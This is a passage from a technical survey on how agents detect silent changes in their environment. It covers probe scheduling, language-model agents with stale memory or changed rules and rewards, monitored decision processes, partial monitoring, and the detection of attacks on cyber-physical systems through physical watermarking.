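On Ant, random pulses detected hardly more faults than would be expected from the false-alarm rate alone. On Humanoid, every method missed at least three quarters of the faults, which is unsurprising with at most seven pulses for 16 motors. In a separate test on four of the robots, detection improved greatly with more probes. The method detected 20% of faults with two opportunities to probe after the fault, 48% with four, and 69% with six.

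Better detection didn't always lead to better performance. On Ant, a competing method that detected only 6% of faults achieved a slightly higher return than matched pulses (0.977 versus 0.973). On Hopper, matched pulses detected no more faults than the best competing method but raised the return from 0.892 to 0.994, because they gave a better estimate of the remaining strength.

The cautious estimates were also less reliable than intended. In tests on four robots, the true return fell below the estimate 15.4% of the time, when the intended limit was 10%. On two simulated walking robots with faults of unfamiliar severity, this happened 26.7% of the time, even though the method abstained in 64% of cases. The experiments also started each test movement from a saved position. A real robot may not be able to return to one, and the purchasing agent can't take back an order.

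### Probes that are too costly or dangerous

The average loss from a probe can hide a much larger risk. If a late part stopped the production line and did as much harm as 100 ordinary late orders, the average loss from an urgent probe with that part would be equivalent to 20 on-time deliveries instead of 0.2. The agent could send B only orders for unimportant parts, but it would then have to assume that B treats orders for important parts the same way.

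A safer option is to order the same part from both suppliers and keep the spare. The factory then pays for extra stock but doesn't depend on B. Some agents can probe with very little effort. For example, a language-model agent can send a software tool a question whose answer it already knows.

Some mistakes can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no schedule of probes can help the agent, because it can't tell which action is which and trying either one commits it permanently.

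They let the agent ask a mentor, such as a surgeon supervising a medical robot, what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that the agent's average loss compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The proof assumes that knowledge from one situation carries over to similar ones.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. Declining gives a reward of 0, while acting can give a reward of up to 1 or a loss of any size. The agent experiments only where its experience of similar inputs guarantees that a mistake won't be catastrophic. If every input is far from anything it knows, it can't experiment safely.

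Neither approach by itself protects against a silent change. Both treat familiar inputs as relatively safe, but after a silent change a dangerous situation can look completely familiar. The agent would then have no reason to ask for help or hold back, and if it asked less and less over time, it would become less likely to discover the change. It would have to keep consulting the mentor about some familiar cases too, and this would help only if the mentor had learned of the change.

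### Why probes should be random

The clerk described in the previous section, who gives B the orders for awkward parts, can also distort the results of probes. Suppose 20% of urgent orders are for awkward parts that no supplier can deliver on time, and nobody records which parts these are. B delivers 75% of the other urgent orders on time, so its usual on-time rate is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

Now suppose the clerk chooses which orders go to B, and half of them are for awkward parts. B's on-time rate will be 37.5%. If the clerk later stops sending B awkward parts, the rate will double to 75%, and a monitor will report a large improvement even though B works as before.

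Choosing the orders by lottery avoids this. On average, 20% of the orders B receives will then be for awkward parts, whatever the clerk prefers, and its rate will stay at 60%. In general, let u be an unrecorded cause, such as the type of part. For orders that someone selects,

P(Y | X, a) = Σ_u P(u | X, a) P(Y | X, a, u)

Selecting the action at random makes u independent of the action once we know X, so P(u | X, a) becomes P(u | X). A change in how people assign orders then can't be mistaken for a change in the supplier.

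The lottery must decide where the order goes, because the bias returns if the clerk can overrule it for awkward parts. The agent should also record which orders were random and analyse them separately, as DARLING does with its probing episodes.

Randomisation doesn't keep the hidden cause constant. If the share of awkward parts rose from 20% to 40%, B's rate would fall from 60% to 45% even if orders were assigned perfectly at random. A's rate among randomly assigned orders would also fall, from 80% to 60%. Comparing both suppliers over the same period would therefore show that A was still better.

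## Do language-model agents notice silent changes in their tools and tasks?

A language-model agent reads a task in plain text and carries it out by calling tools, such as an email service or a supplier's ordering system. In published tests, these agents often continue as before when a tool or task changes silently, unless their developers have given them a routine for checking what they know. An agent that relies on notes from earlier tasks can do worse than one with no memory.

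### Facts, rules and rewards

A stored fact can change while the agent's instructions and tools look the same. Suppose the purchasing agent emails its orders to an address from supplier A's directory, and the supplier gives that address to another department. The directory works as before, but an agent that remembers the old address will send its orders to the wrong people.

The rules for how actions work can also change, as in the drop, and so can the reward. If the factory ran out of storage space, it might start to count early deliveries as failures, even though A delivered as before.

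Only changes in rules and rewards are mechanism changes. A changed fact, like the staffing shortage at A's warehouse, causes a concept shift for an agent that doesn't observe it, and the agent can fix this by looking up the missing input.

Whether something is a fact or a rule depends on what we include in the state. For example, which key opens a door is a rule if the state lists only doors and keys, but a fact if the state also describes the inside of the lock.

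Researchers have tested all three kinds of change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) alters facts in a benchmark called StaleWorld. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) alters the rules of a game. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) includes tests in which only the reward changes.

| What changes | Test | Example of a silent change | Mechanism change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | StaleWorld | A phone number passes to a different person | No |
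| Rules for actions | EvoBelief's door game | A different key opens the door | Yes |
| Rewards | GLOVE's hidden changes | A shop scores red, not yellow, as a "warm colour" | Yes |

Other benchmarks make changes that the agent can see. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds, reorganises and retires tools, so the agent's list of tools changes. This tests whether an agent can adapt, but not whether it notices a silent change.

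### When a stored fact goes out of date

StaleWorld has 787 tasks that use simulated apps for music, payments, phone calls, email, notes and files. The agent attempts each task six times and keeps its notes between attempts. In the stable version of a task, the data stays the same. In the changed version, Ren and Zhang edit the database after the third attempt so that the correct answer or recipient changes. The agent's instructions don't mention the edit.

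For example, a user asks the agent to send money to a contact and gives the contact's phone number. The agent looks up who has that number and stores the person's payment address. Before the fourth attempt, the number passes to someone else, so the stored address is now wrong.

Running both versions separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task. The calculation is a difference-in-differences:

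effect = (changed version, after − before) − (stable version, after − before)

For an agent that retrieves its old notes, success on the 700 main tasks fell by 0.600 (from 0.784 to 0.184) after the change, but rose by 0.048 (from 0.786 to 0.834) in the stable version. The estimated effect of the change is therefore −0.600 − 0.048 = −0.648. The estimate without the stable version, −0.600, understates the damage because practice would otherwise have made the agent slightly better.

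The table shows results for attempts four to six. The last column counts attempts in the changed version where the agent sent money or a message to the wrong person, or made a similar mistake, out of 849 attempts at tasks that require an action.

| Agent | Success, stable version | Success, changed version | Wrong-target actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.724 | 0.689 | 1 |
| Retrieves old notes | 0.834 | 0.184 | 143 |
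| Checks notes first | 0.807 | 0.706 | 1 |

The agent with unchecked notes had tools to look up the current facts. But after the change, it gave the old answer in all 1,260 attempts at questions it had previously answered correctly.

Feedback helps only after the first mistake. In one variant, Ren and Zhang deleted a note as soon as an attempt that used it failed. The success rate was 0.080 on the first attempt after the change and 0.699 on the next two, and the agent still made 111 wrong-target actions. They point out that an agent nobody is monitoring would not get this feedback.

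### Checking a note before using it

The proposed remedy is to attach a derivation certificate to each note. The certificate lists the lookups f₁, f₂, … that support the answer and the values v₁, v₂, … that they returned at the time. Before the agent reuses a note, a program repeats the lookups. For the payment, it looks up who has the phone number and what their payment address is. The program accepts the note only if every value is the same. Otherwise, the agent solves the task again from scratch. The lookups only read data and don't use the language model, so they take little compute.

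Checking costs less than always starting from scratch when

cost of a check < p × (cost of solving − cost of reusing the note)

where p is the probability that the note is still valid. If solving costs 100 units, reusing a note costs 10 and 95% of notes are valid, a check is worthwhile at any price below 85.5. Comparing a check with blind trust gives a different limit, because the benefit then comes from avoiding mistakes. If a misdirected payment costs 1,000 units, the limit is 0.05 × (1,000 − 100 + 10) = 45.5.

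Certificates reduced the difference between the stable and changed versions to about 10 percentage points. Most of the remaining difference came from the difficulty of solving the tasks again. Even an agent that knew exactly which notes had expired reached only 0.719 in the changed version.

The program rejected all 537 outdated certificates on the first attempt after the change. Ren and Zhang had designed the certificates for known families of tasks and had already confirmed that they would reject the old answers, which makes the perfect result less impressive. In a more demanding test, the language model wrote its own checks for 87 unfamiliar tasks. It produced usable checks for 54, and these rejected 34 of 37 outdated notes. The success rate after the change was 0.559, barely above the 0.552 of an agent with no memory, although each success cost 23% less.

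False alarms were rare too. When the researchers changed only data that didn't affect the answer, such as the play counts of other songs, none of 3,271 checks rejected a valid note.

Some certificates save time by leaving out values that could change the answer. To confirm which song a user has played most, a program could read the play count of every song in the library. A shorter certificate records which songs the library contains but the counts of only the top three. If the fortieth song jumps to first place, every recorded value still matches. The shorter certificates caught none of 18 such jumps, while checking every item caught them all but raised the average number of lookups from 8.8 to 27.6. A change at the unused supplier, B, can be missed in the same way, but checking for it requires a trial order, which costs far more than looking up a play count.

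A simpler policy is to make every note expire after a set number of attempts. Ren and Zhang tried this on sequences of ten attempts with changes at irregular times. With notes that expired after two attempts, the success rate after a change was 0.696, compared with 0.891 for an extended form of certificate. The expiring notes also needed about twice as many calls to the language model. Part of the extended system's advantage came from also reporting to the model what had changed and replaying actions that had worked before.

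A certificate protects the agent only at the moment of the check. *EnvOS* (Kadu and Gopal, 2026) studies values that change after an agent has seen them but before it acts. Whether an agent caught the change varied with the model and interface. The paper also shows that an agent can seem to have missed a change that never took effect, and that a faulty grader can mark its response wrongly. EnvOS therefore confirms before each test that the change works, the task is still solvable and the grader can tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

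StaleWorld changes the answer to every task in its changed version, whereas most real notes probably stay valid for some time. If a share q of remembered tasks had changed, average success would be 0.834 − 0.650q with unchecked notes and 0.807 − 0.101q with certificates. Certificates give higher success only when more than about 5% of tasks have changed. Below that, they are still worth having if a payment to the wrong person is much worse than an unfinished task.

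### When the rules change

Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief in MiniGrid, a grid game. In each episode, the agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. It can choose from three keys. The blue key opens the door for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent isn't told about the switch. The red key matches the door but never works.

EvoBelief leaves the language model itself unchanged and stores what it learns as hypotheses of the form

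condition and action ⇒ result

For example, if the door is locked and the agent is holding the blue key, using the key opens the door. Each hypothesis goes through up to four stages:

1. The system predicts the result of each action. A wrong prediction, or a gap in its knowledge that affects the next decision, leads it to form one or more hypotheses.
2. It tests them, either on later events in ordinary play or by spending some of its steps on an experiment. It fixes in advance which results would count for or against each hypothesis.
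3. It starts to rely on a hypothesis, now called a rule, after support from at least two episodes with different objects or positions. At least one piece of support must come from a decision that the hypothesis did not influence.
4. If a rule fails, the system narrows it to the conditions in which it still holds. After repeated failures that leave it with no support, the system retires it.

In one run, the agent based every plan from episode 6 to episode 20 on a blue-key rule. The rule failed at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22, and the system discarded the evidence from before the switch. The agent was succeeding again by episode 24, and an experiment confirmed a green-key rule in episode 26.

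The table gives success for three versions of the game, with 60 episodes before the switch and 60 after it. The comparison agent used the same language model but could not act on learned rules.

| Version of the game | EvoBelief | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 83.3% → 78.3% | 48.3% → 50.0% |
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 61.7% → 95.0% | 0% → 0% |
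| The key only unlocks the door, and the agent must open it with empty hands | 78.3% → 81.7% | 1.7% → 0% |

The success rate in the second version rose by about 33 percentage points, but the switch can't have caused that. During the first 20 episodes the agent was also learning the box's rule, which stayed the same afterwards. A version with no switch, like the one in StaleWorld, would have shown how much the switch reduced success.

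The agent needed experiments to learn the rules. Without them, its success rate in the two harder versions was 0.8% before the switch and zero after it, compared with 70.0% and 88.3% for the full system. Because success was almost as low before the switch, these results don't show that the agent needed experiments to notice the change. It discovered the switch when the old key stopped working in ordinary play.

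The switch, like the drop, was therefore easy to notice. EvoBelief runs an experiment only when no trusted rule already answers the question. If a shortcut to the box had opened while the blue key still worked, the old plan would have kept succeeding, and the agent would have had little reason to look for another. Such an agent would likewise keep ordering from A after B had improved.

MiniGrid also has no randomness, so a failure is strong evidence that a rule is wrong. In the purchasing example, A always had some late deliveries, so an agent that gave up on A after two late urgent orders in a row would do so about every 30 urgent orders, or three days, even if nothing had changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that settings with random outcomes would need statistical tests instead of counts. They also found that letting the agent act on a rule after a single success made almost no difference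 (68.3% success instead of 69.6%), as one would expect in a game where the same action always has the same result.

*AdaExploreBench* (2026) also changes hidden rules without telling agents, so they must detect the change from altered results. It finds that current agents still lag at exploring and adapting.

### When the reward changes

In one of Yin and Du's tests, an agent shops for an item in a "warm colour" in WebShop, a simulated online store. At first yellow items earn full marks, and later red ones do, but the request and the web pages stay the same. In FrozenLake, a grid game, the agent can walk to either of two goals, worth 1 and 0.5, and the two values are later swapped.

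GLOVE stores each state and action with the result that followed, including any reward. When the agent takes the same action in the same state again, the new result is surprising if

Q(result | state, action) < ε

where Q is the share of matching records with that result and ε is a small threshold. After enough surprises in a row, GLOVE repeats the action several times, deletes the old records and stores the new results. The surprise rule is a rough version of a conditional independence test, and repeating the action is a probe.

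Yin and Du added GLOVE to four memory systems, using GPT-4o as the language model. One system only retrieves old records. MemoryBank gives older memories less weight, Voyager refines its records using feedback, and Generative Agents draws general lessons from its records. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after the change, with each score based on 20 rounds.

| Memory system | WebShop | WebShop with GLOVE | FrozenLake | FrozenLake with GLOVE |
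|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 100 → 75 | 97.5 → 93.8 | 47.5 → 50 | 35 → 97.5 |
| MemoryBank | 100 → 81.2 | 98.8 → 98.8 | 62.5 → 57.5 | 67.5 → 97.5 |
| Voyager | 98.8 → 75 | 98.8 → 98.8 | 67.5 → 50 | 40 → 97.5 |
| Generative Agents | 98.8 → 75 | 98.8 → 75 | 62.5 → 50 | 62.5 → 92.5 |

GLOVE helped in seven of the eight cases. In WebShop, an agent with no memory scored 87.5 after the change, higher than any of the four memory systems scored without GLOVE.

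An agent's FrozenLake score can rise after the reversal even if the agent doesn't notice the change. With Llama 3.3 70B and simple retrieval but no GLOVE, the score rose from 42.5 to 95. An agent would get those scores by reaching the lower-reward goal in 17 of the first 20 rounds, then reaching the same goal in 19 of the next 20, after its reward had doubled.

Yin and Du describe how a GLOVE agent found the better of two goals after their values changed. The agent went to the goal that used to be worth 1 and received 0.5, so GLOVE corrected the record. Both goals now had a recorded value of 0.5. Seeing that neither path led to a full score, the agent explored again and discovered that the other goal had risen to 1. If only the second goal's value had changed, the agent would have found nothing unexpected on its usual path.

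An agent's memory can also keep it from discovering a change. In a separate FrozenLake test, the holes in the ice changed position twice. After the first change, stepping down from a certain square led into a hole, and the agent recorded this. The second change made the step safe again. An agent that kept only the latest result for each action never moved down in 381 moves, so it never learned that the step was safe. Its success fell from 16 rounds in 20 to none, while an agent with GLOVE succeeded in 15. Yin and Du explain that GLOVE rechecks suspect records even for actions the agent avoids, but the algorithm in their paper checks only actions the agent has just taken.

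The surprise rule would work poorly for the suppliers. Before the drop, 20% of urgent orders to A arrive late, so if ε were 0.05, a late order would never count as a surprise and the agent would never detect the drop. If ε were 0.3 and GLOVE waited for five late orders in a row, it would take about 62 urgent orders to detect the drop and would raise a false alarm about once in 3,900 orders. The whole-number CUSUM does better, taking about 30 orders to detect the drop and raising a false alarm about once in 10,000, because it doesn't start over after each on-time delivery.

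Repeating the action would be slow as well. One repeat is enough in a game without chance, but estimating A's on-time rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence could take 220 orders by Yin and Du's formula, and each result would be delayed by 20 days.

When an action is unsafe to repeat, GLOVE stops using the doubtful records and waits for similar situations to arise naturally. In FrozenLake, this delayed recovery from episode 26 to 32 after one change and from episode 45 to 54 after another. Whether or not it can safely repeat an action, GLOVE must receive the new reward or some other sign of it, as Yin and Du state.

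### Evidence from real tools

Games and simulated apps are good for showing that a failure can happen. An agent that trusts old notes without checking them could make the same mistake in a real payment app. The remedies' success rates are a weaker guide to deployment, because the tests give clear results soon after each action and often let the agent restart from the same position. The tests also mostly used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Stronger models may check more often without a special routine.

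Many agents keep a library of skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as testing software or setting up a server. A skill goes out of date when a software package, web address or setting it depends on changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies real skills and presents SkillGuard, which finds outdated ones before an agent uses them. SkillGuard identifies the assumptions a skill's procedure depends on and checks them against public sources such as package registries. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but ignores one in a passing comment.

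That sorting step prevents many false alarms. A monitor that checked every address and version number had a false-alarm rate of 40%, while SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 test cases where nothing relevant had changed.

Fan and colleagues then used SkillGuard to scan 49 real skills, 22 of which had already gone out of date. It flagged 12 of the 22 and missed ten. It also flagged two other skills, which reviewers later decided were outdated as well.

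SkillGuard doesn't run the skills, so it mainly finds changes that leave a public trace, such as a new version number or a dead link. In effect, it still monitors inputs, though better ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a change in how a service handles the same request if the service's address and documentation stay the same.

Real services sometimes misread a request without reporting an error. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) used a commercial service's API to run four searches for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. Every response had a success code.

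| Job level in the request | Company size in the request | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | None given | 160,884 |

The service requires a comma in the size range. When the request had a hyphen, the service ignored the range and returned as many results as it would have without a range. This is a mismatch at one point in time, not a recorded change. But if the service had accepted hyphens until yesterday, an agent would see the same normal response with a plausible number.

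Agents are bad at spotting wrong values that look plausible. In an experiment by Kraishan, cited in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), agents flagged these values far less often than explicit errors. Adding a second language model as a judge doesn't solve the problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured silent failures in 15 real APIs. A judge with no extra evidence left about 70% of answers wrong, even when it could block them.

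The paper's alternative is to test an invariant, a relationship that must hold if the API works. For example, the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total. If the total is 160,884 vice presidents and the service finds 28,417 at companies of the right size, it should find 132,467 at companies of other sizes, assuming it knows every company's size. If it ignored size in both searches, each would return all 160,884, and the sum would be twice the total.

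This kind of probe takes only a few extra queries and needs no record of how the service used to behave. It can still miss a change that affects all the counts consistently. If the service began to include contractors in a company's size, some companies would move from one group to the other, but the two counts would still add up to 160,884.

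## Which changes stay hidden even from an agent that probes?

A change stays hidden from a probing agent if every action the agent is allowed to take would give the same observations as before. This can happen because nobody records the outcome that matters, because safety rules forbid the only action that would reveal the change, or because someone falsifies the records. To detect the change, the agent needs a new measurement, an outside check or permission to take other actions, since more data of the same kind won't reveal it.

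### When two worlds look the same

Write h for everything the agent has done and observed so far, a for its next action and o for what it observes next. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product, over all its steps, of

π(a | h) × P(o | h, a)

Two worlds are indistinguishable to an agent if every trajectory has the same probability in both, under every policy the agent may run. Any given policy chooses actions the same way in both worlds, so trajectory probabilities can differ only through the probability of the next observation given the history and action. A change in that probability stays hidden if no permitted policy can reach the histories and actions it affects.

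A schedule of probes is itself a policy, even if it adapts to earlier results. So if the worlds before and after a change are indistinguishable under every policy, any alarm rule is equally likely to trigger in both, as with input-only monitors. A dormant change only has to be indistinguishable under the current policy, so a probe can still reveal it.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for worlds that differ only in their rewards. Not every hidden difference matters. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) calls a problem solvable if one policy is best in all the worlds the agent can't tell apart, unsolvable if no policy is, and hopeless if every policy is best in at least one of them.

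### Rewards that the agent never sees

Suppose supplier A switches to a cheaper alloy. Its parts arrive on time as often as before, but the share that last after installation falls from 95%, the same as the other supplier's, to 60%. The delivery log doesn't record these failures. The factory benefits only from parts that arrive on time and last.

| | A: urgent / routine | B: urgent / routine |
|---|---|---|
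| On time in the log, before and after | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| On time and lasting, before | 0.76 / 0.475 | 0.57 / 0.38 |
| On time and lasting, after | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.57 / 0.38 |

The agent should now order everything from B, which would give the factory 9.5 useful parts a day instead of 7.8. But the log has the same distribution as before, whichever supplier the agent uses. Probing B would even mislead the agent by confirming that A delivers on time more often.

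*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for such problems. The environment produces a reward after every action, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees the reward or a blank. The monitor can have its own states, actions and penalties. For example, a household robot may get feedback only when its owner is home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it sees a blank, but the spill still reduces its total reward.

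How the agent treats blanks matters a good deal. Parisi and colleagues tested several learning rules in small grids where reaching a goal earns 1 point, stepping on some squares loses 10, and monitoring loses 0.2 per step. An agent that treated blanks as zero walked over the penalty squares unmonitored. An agent that ignored blanks never learned to do without monitoring. The rule that worked in all the grids kept an average of the rewards seen for each state and action, and used it to fill in the blanks. Parisi and colleagues prove that this rule finds the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, every reward is sometimes visible, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

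The proof also assumes that the rewards don't change. In a stable world, once the agent knows the rewards, its best policy is to stop accepting a penalty to see them. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the agent does best by leaving the monitor off and collecting a reward it doesn't see. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's simulated plant-watering robot also soon stopped asking for monitoring. If the rewards then changed, such an agent would keep using outdated averages in place of the rewards it doesn't see. The change would be dormant, and the agent could detect it by occasionally accepting the penalty to check.

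Some rewards are never visible, whatever the agent does. Kazemipour and colleagues give an example with three paths: one leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which. Their agent first looks for a way to observe the third path's reward, then assumes that path leads to the snake and takes the gold. Their method's learning time grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. They show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable, so if rewards are visible only one time in 20, learning can take about 20 times as long.

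Assuming the worst doesn't help the purchasing agent, because it can't see whether either supplier's parts last. In the worst case all the parts fail, so every choice is equally bad. If only B supplied proof that its parts last, assuming the worst would favour B even before A changed its alloy, when A was the better choice.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar cases

An agent can sometimes infer hidden rewards from visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling let their robot see rewards only in the left half of a room. A neural network trained on those rewards predicted rewards in the right half about as well as in the left, and the robot watered plants properly in both halves. The problem is formally unsolvable, because watering could have been harmful on the right without the robot ever finding out. The robot succeeded because the same rule happened to hold on both sides.

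They then put cacti, which watering harms, only in the right half. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants. A more cautious version trained 500 reward models and planned for the worst of ten drawn at random. It cut the watering of one unfamiliar plant by about 80%, but it watered ordinary plants in the unmonitored half 16% more often than the original robot did. This kind of caution, like asking a mentor for help only in unfamiliar situations, is unlikely to protect against a silent change.

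### Auditing the outcome

The factory can make the alloy change visible by checking some of A's parts after installation. The failure rate rises from 5% to 40%, so each checked part provides 0.56 units of evidence on average. If the factory accepts one false alarm per 10,000 checks, a CUSUM needs about 17 parts to detect the change. If someone checks one part each day, a month after that part was installed, the alarm comes about 17 days after the first affected part is checked.

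The factory should choose the parts at random, not tell A which ones it will check, and start checking before it suspects a problem. If it began auditing both suppliers only after the change, it would still find that A's parts fail more often than B's, which is enough to choose a supplier. But it couldn't tell that A had changed, because it would have no earlier failure rate to compare.

### Hopeless games

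Partial monitoring is the theory of how much an agent loses when it can't see its losses directly. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) study repeated games of this kind in *Partial monitoring*. In each round, the agent chooses an action and the environment produces an outcome. Fixed rules turn the action and outcome into a loss and a feedback signal, and the agent sees only the signal.

Suppose every part arrives on time, and B's parts always last but cost more. Each cell gives the loss, then the feedback.

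| Action | A's part would last | A's part would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Order from A | 0, "on time" | 1, "on time" |
| Order from B | 0.3, "on time" | 0.3, "on time" |
| Order from A and inspect later | 0.1, "lasts" | 1.1, "fails" |

If the agent can't inspect, it sees the same feedback whether A's parts last or fail, so on average it sends A the same share p of its orders in both cases. Over T orders, its regret is 0.3(1 − p)T if A's parts always last and 0.7pT if they always fail. The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.21T, so no method can guarantee regret below 210 per 1,000 orders. Games like this, in which regret must grow in proportion to time, are called hopeless.

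Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, give the condition for avoiding this. For any two actions a and b, there must be a function w such that, for every outcome o,

loss(a, o) − loss(b, o) = Σ_c w(c, feedback from c when the outcome is o)

The sum covers all available actions c. Without inspection, the left side for A and B is −0.3 if A's part would last and 0.7 if it would fail, but the right side is the same in both cases. With inspection, w can be −0.3 for "lasts", 0.7 for "fails" and 0 for everything else, so the game is no longer hopeless.

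It is still a hard game, in which the best possible regret grows as T^(2/3), because the agent can learn only by inspecting, which is never the best action since it always costs more than ordering from A without inspection. In an easy game, regret grows only as √T because, as *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) explains, the agent can compare two actions using only feedback from actions at least as good as they are. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example of a service that can answer a question with a cheap language model or pay for a stronger one. It learns whether the cheap model's answer was right only if it pays, but paying is sometimes the best choice anyway. For 73,000 orders, or ten years, √T is about 270 and T^(2/3) is about 1,750, before constants.

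*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2019) completes the classification for games whose outcomes can follow any sequence, including one that changes halfway. But its regret measure compares the agent with the best single action for the whole run, so low regret doesn't guarantee that the agent will respond to a change, even in an easy game.

### When rules forbid the revealing action

A safety rule can turn a dormant change into a hidden one by forbidding the policies that would reveal it. Suppose the factory bans urgent orders to B because B is unreliable, and B's urgent rate then rises from 0.6 to 0.95. If nothing else at B changes, no permitted policy can reveal the improvement, so the factory can't find out whether the reason for the ban still holds.

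An agent that is not allowed to probe with one action can use a permitted action instead if the same cause affects both. Suppose the agent may still send routine orders to B, and B improved by hiring more drivers, which also raised its on-time rate for routine orders from 0.4 to 0.75. The agent would need about 36 routine orders to detect the change. While B is unchanged, each of these orders loses an average of 0.1 on-time deliveries, half as much as an urgent probe. But if B improved only its express service, the agent could not detect the change from routine orders.

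An alarm from the substitute shows that something at B has changed, but not how well B now handles urgent orders. The agent could use the alarm to ask for a supervised trial. Someone would have to approve the risk, but about 28 urgent orders would be enough for the trial.

Some permitted actions reveal their results only occasionally. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, Ryabchenko and Mou (2025) study agents whose chance of observing the state depends on the action they choose. As with missing labels, detection takes longer when a safe action reveals its result less often.

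The ban might not apply to an outside observer. If a neighbouring factory sends B ten urgent orders a day and shares its records, then after the usual 20-day wait, 28 results arrive within three days. The purchasing agent loses nothing, but it has to assume that B treats both customers the same way.

The neighbour's records can also mislead if someone there chooses which parts to order from B. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) studies hidden conditions that distort logged data like this, and shows that the true rewards can't be identified from the data alone. Observable proxies can make up for this if they vary enough with the hidden condition to reveal its effect. For example, a part's weight and shape might be proxies for how awkward it is to deliver. Without adequate proxies, the neighbour could choose some of its orders to B at random.

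### When someone hides the change

A supplier might falsify delivery records to hide a decline. Engineers who protect power grids and water networks face a similar problem, because an attacker may interfere with both the equipment and its sensors. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a general condition for an attack to escape detection. Write y(x, u) for the sensor readings over time when the system starts in state x and the attacker adds the inputs u. The attack is undetectable if, for some starting states x₁ and x₂,

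y(x₁, u) = y(x₂, 0)

A normal run could have produced exactly the same readings. This is the earlier criterion applied to a system without randomness.

A monitor that checks each set of readings separately can't detect any attack that alters only the physical process. One that also checks how readings follow one another misses only attacks whose readings the system could also have produced without an attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that adding a secret test signal doesn't reduce the set of undetectable attacks. They assume a linear system, so the signal changes the readings by the same amount whether or not there is an attack.

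Test pulses could still reveal the weakened motors in the robot experiments, because a weak motor responds differently to the pulse. The attacks in this proof add something to the system without changing how it responds to test signals. The proof also covers the worst case, an attacker who knows the whole system and its current state, though many real attackers know less.

### Physical watermarking

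In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back while interfering with the equipment. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence now called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. Replayed readings contain the response to an earlier signal, so they don't match the current one.

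For example, suppose a controller holds a tank's temperature steady apart from independent random variation with variance 1. It adds a random adjustment with variance s to each command, and the next reading should shift by the same amount. If an attacker replays old readings, the average evidence per reading is

D = ½[2s − ln(1 + s)]

The table uses the formula for detection delay, ln(γ)/D, with one false alarm per 10,000 readings.

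| Watermark variance s | Increase in temperature variance | Readings needed to detect replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Never detected |
| 0.01 | 1% | About 1,830 |
| 0.25 | 25% | About 67 |
| 1 | 100% | About 14 |

A stronger watermark reveals a replay attack sooner, but it disturbs the process even when nobody is attacking. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, choose the signal by trading off these two effects. Their method learns how the system behaves while it runs, and they prove that its watermark converges to the best one. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the controller and the watermark together, and also chooses which controls carry the watermark.

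A watermark alarm can come from an attack or from a fault such as a weakened heater, because either can make the measured temperature respond wrongly to the signal. Watermarking is therefore also useful for detecting changes in dynamics that no attacker caused, but someone still has to inspect the equipment to find the cause.

Whoever falsifies the readings must also not know the signal. The purchasing agent could add a random number of spare bolts, from one to ten, to each order and check whether the delivery record shows the same number. A program that replayed last year's records would give the right number only one time in ten. But Supplier A reads every order and could copy the number into a false record.

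### Measurements that the attacker doesn't control

Knowing the system's true starting state can expose some attacks that a watermark can't. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) describes zero dynamics attacks, which a monitor can't detect without information about the real starting state, because the readings are consistent with a normal run from a different one. For the factory, a stocktake could provide that information, because a false delivery record would then have to agree with a known number of parts.

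Another approach is to connect an extra system to the equipment and monitor both. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) designs such a system to detect zero dynamics attacks even if the attacker knows how it works and can falsify data on every communication channel.

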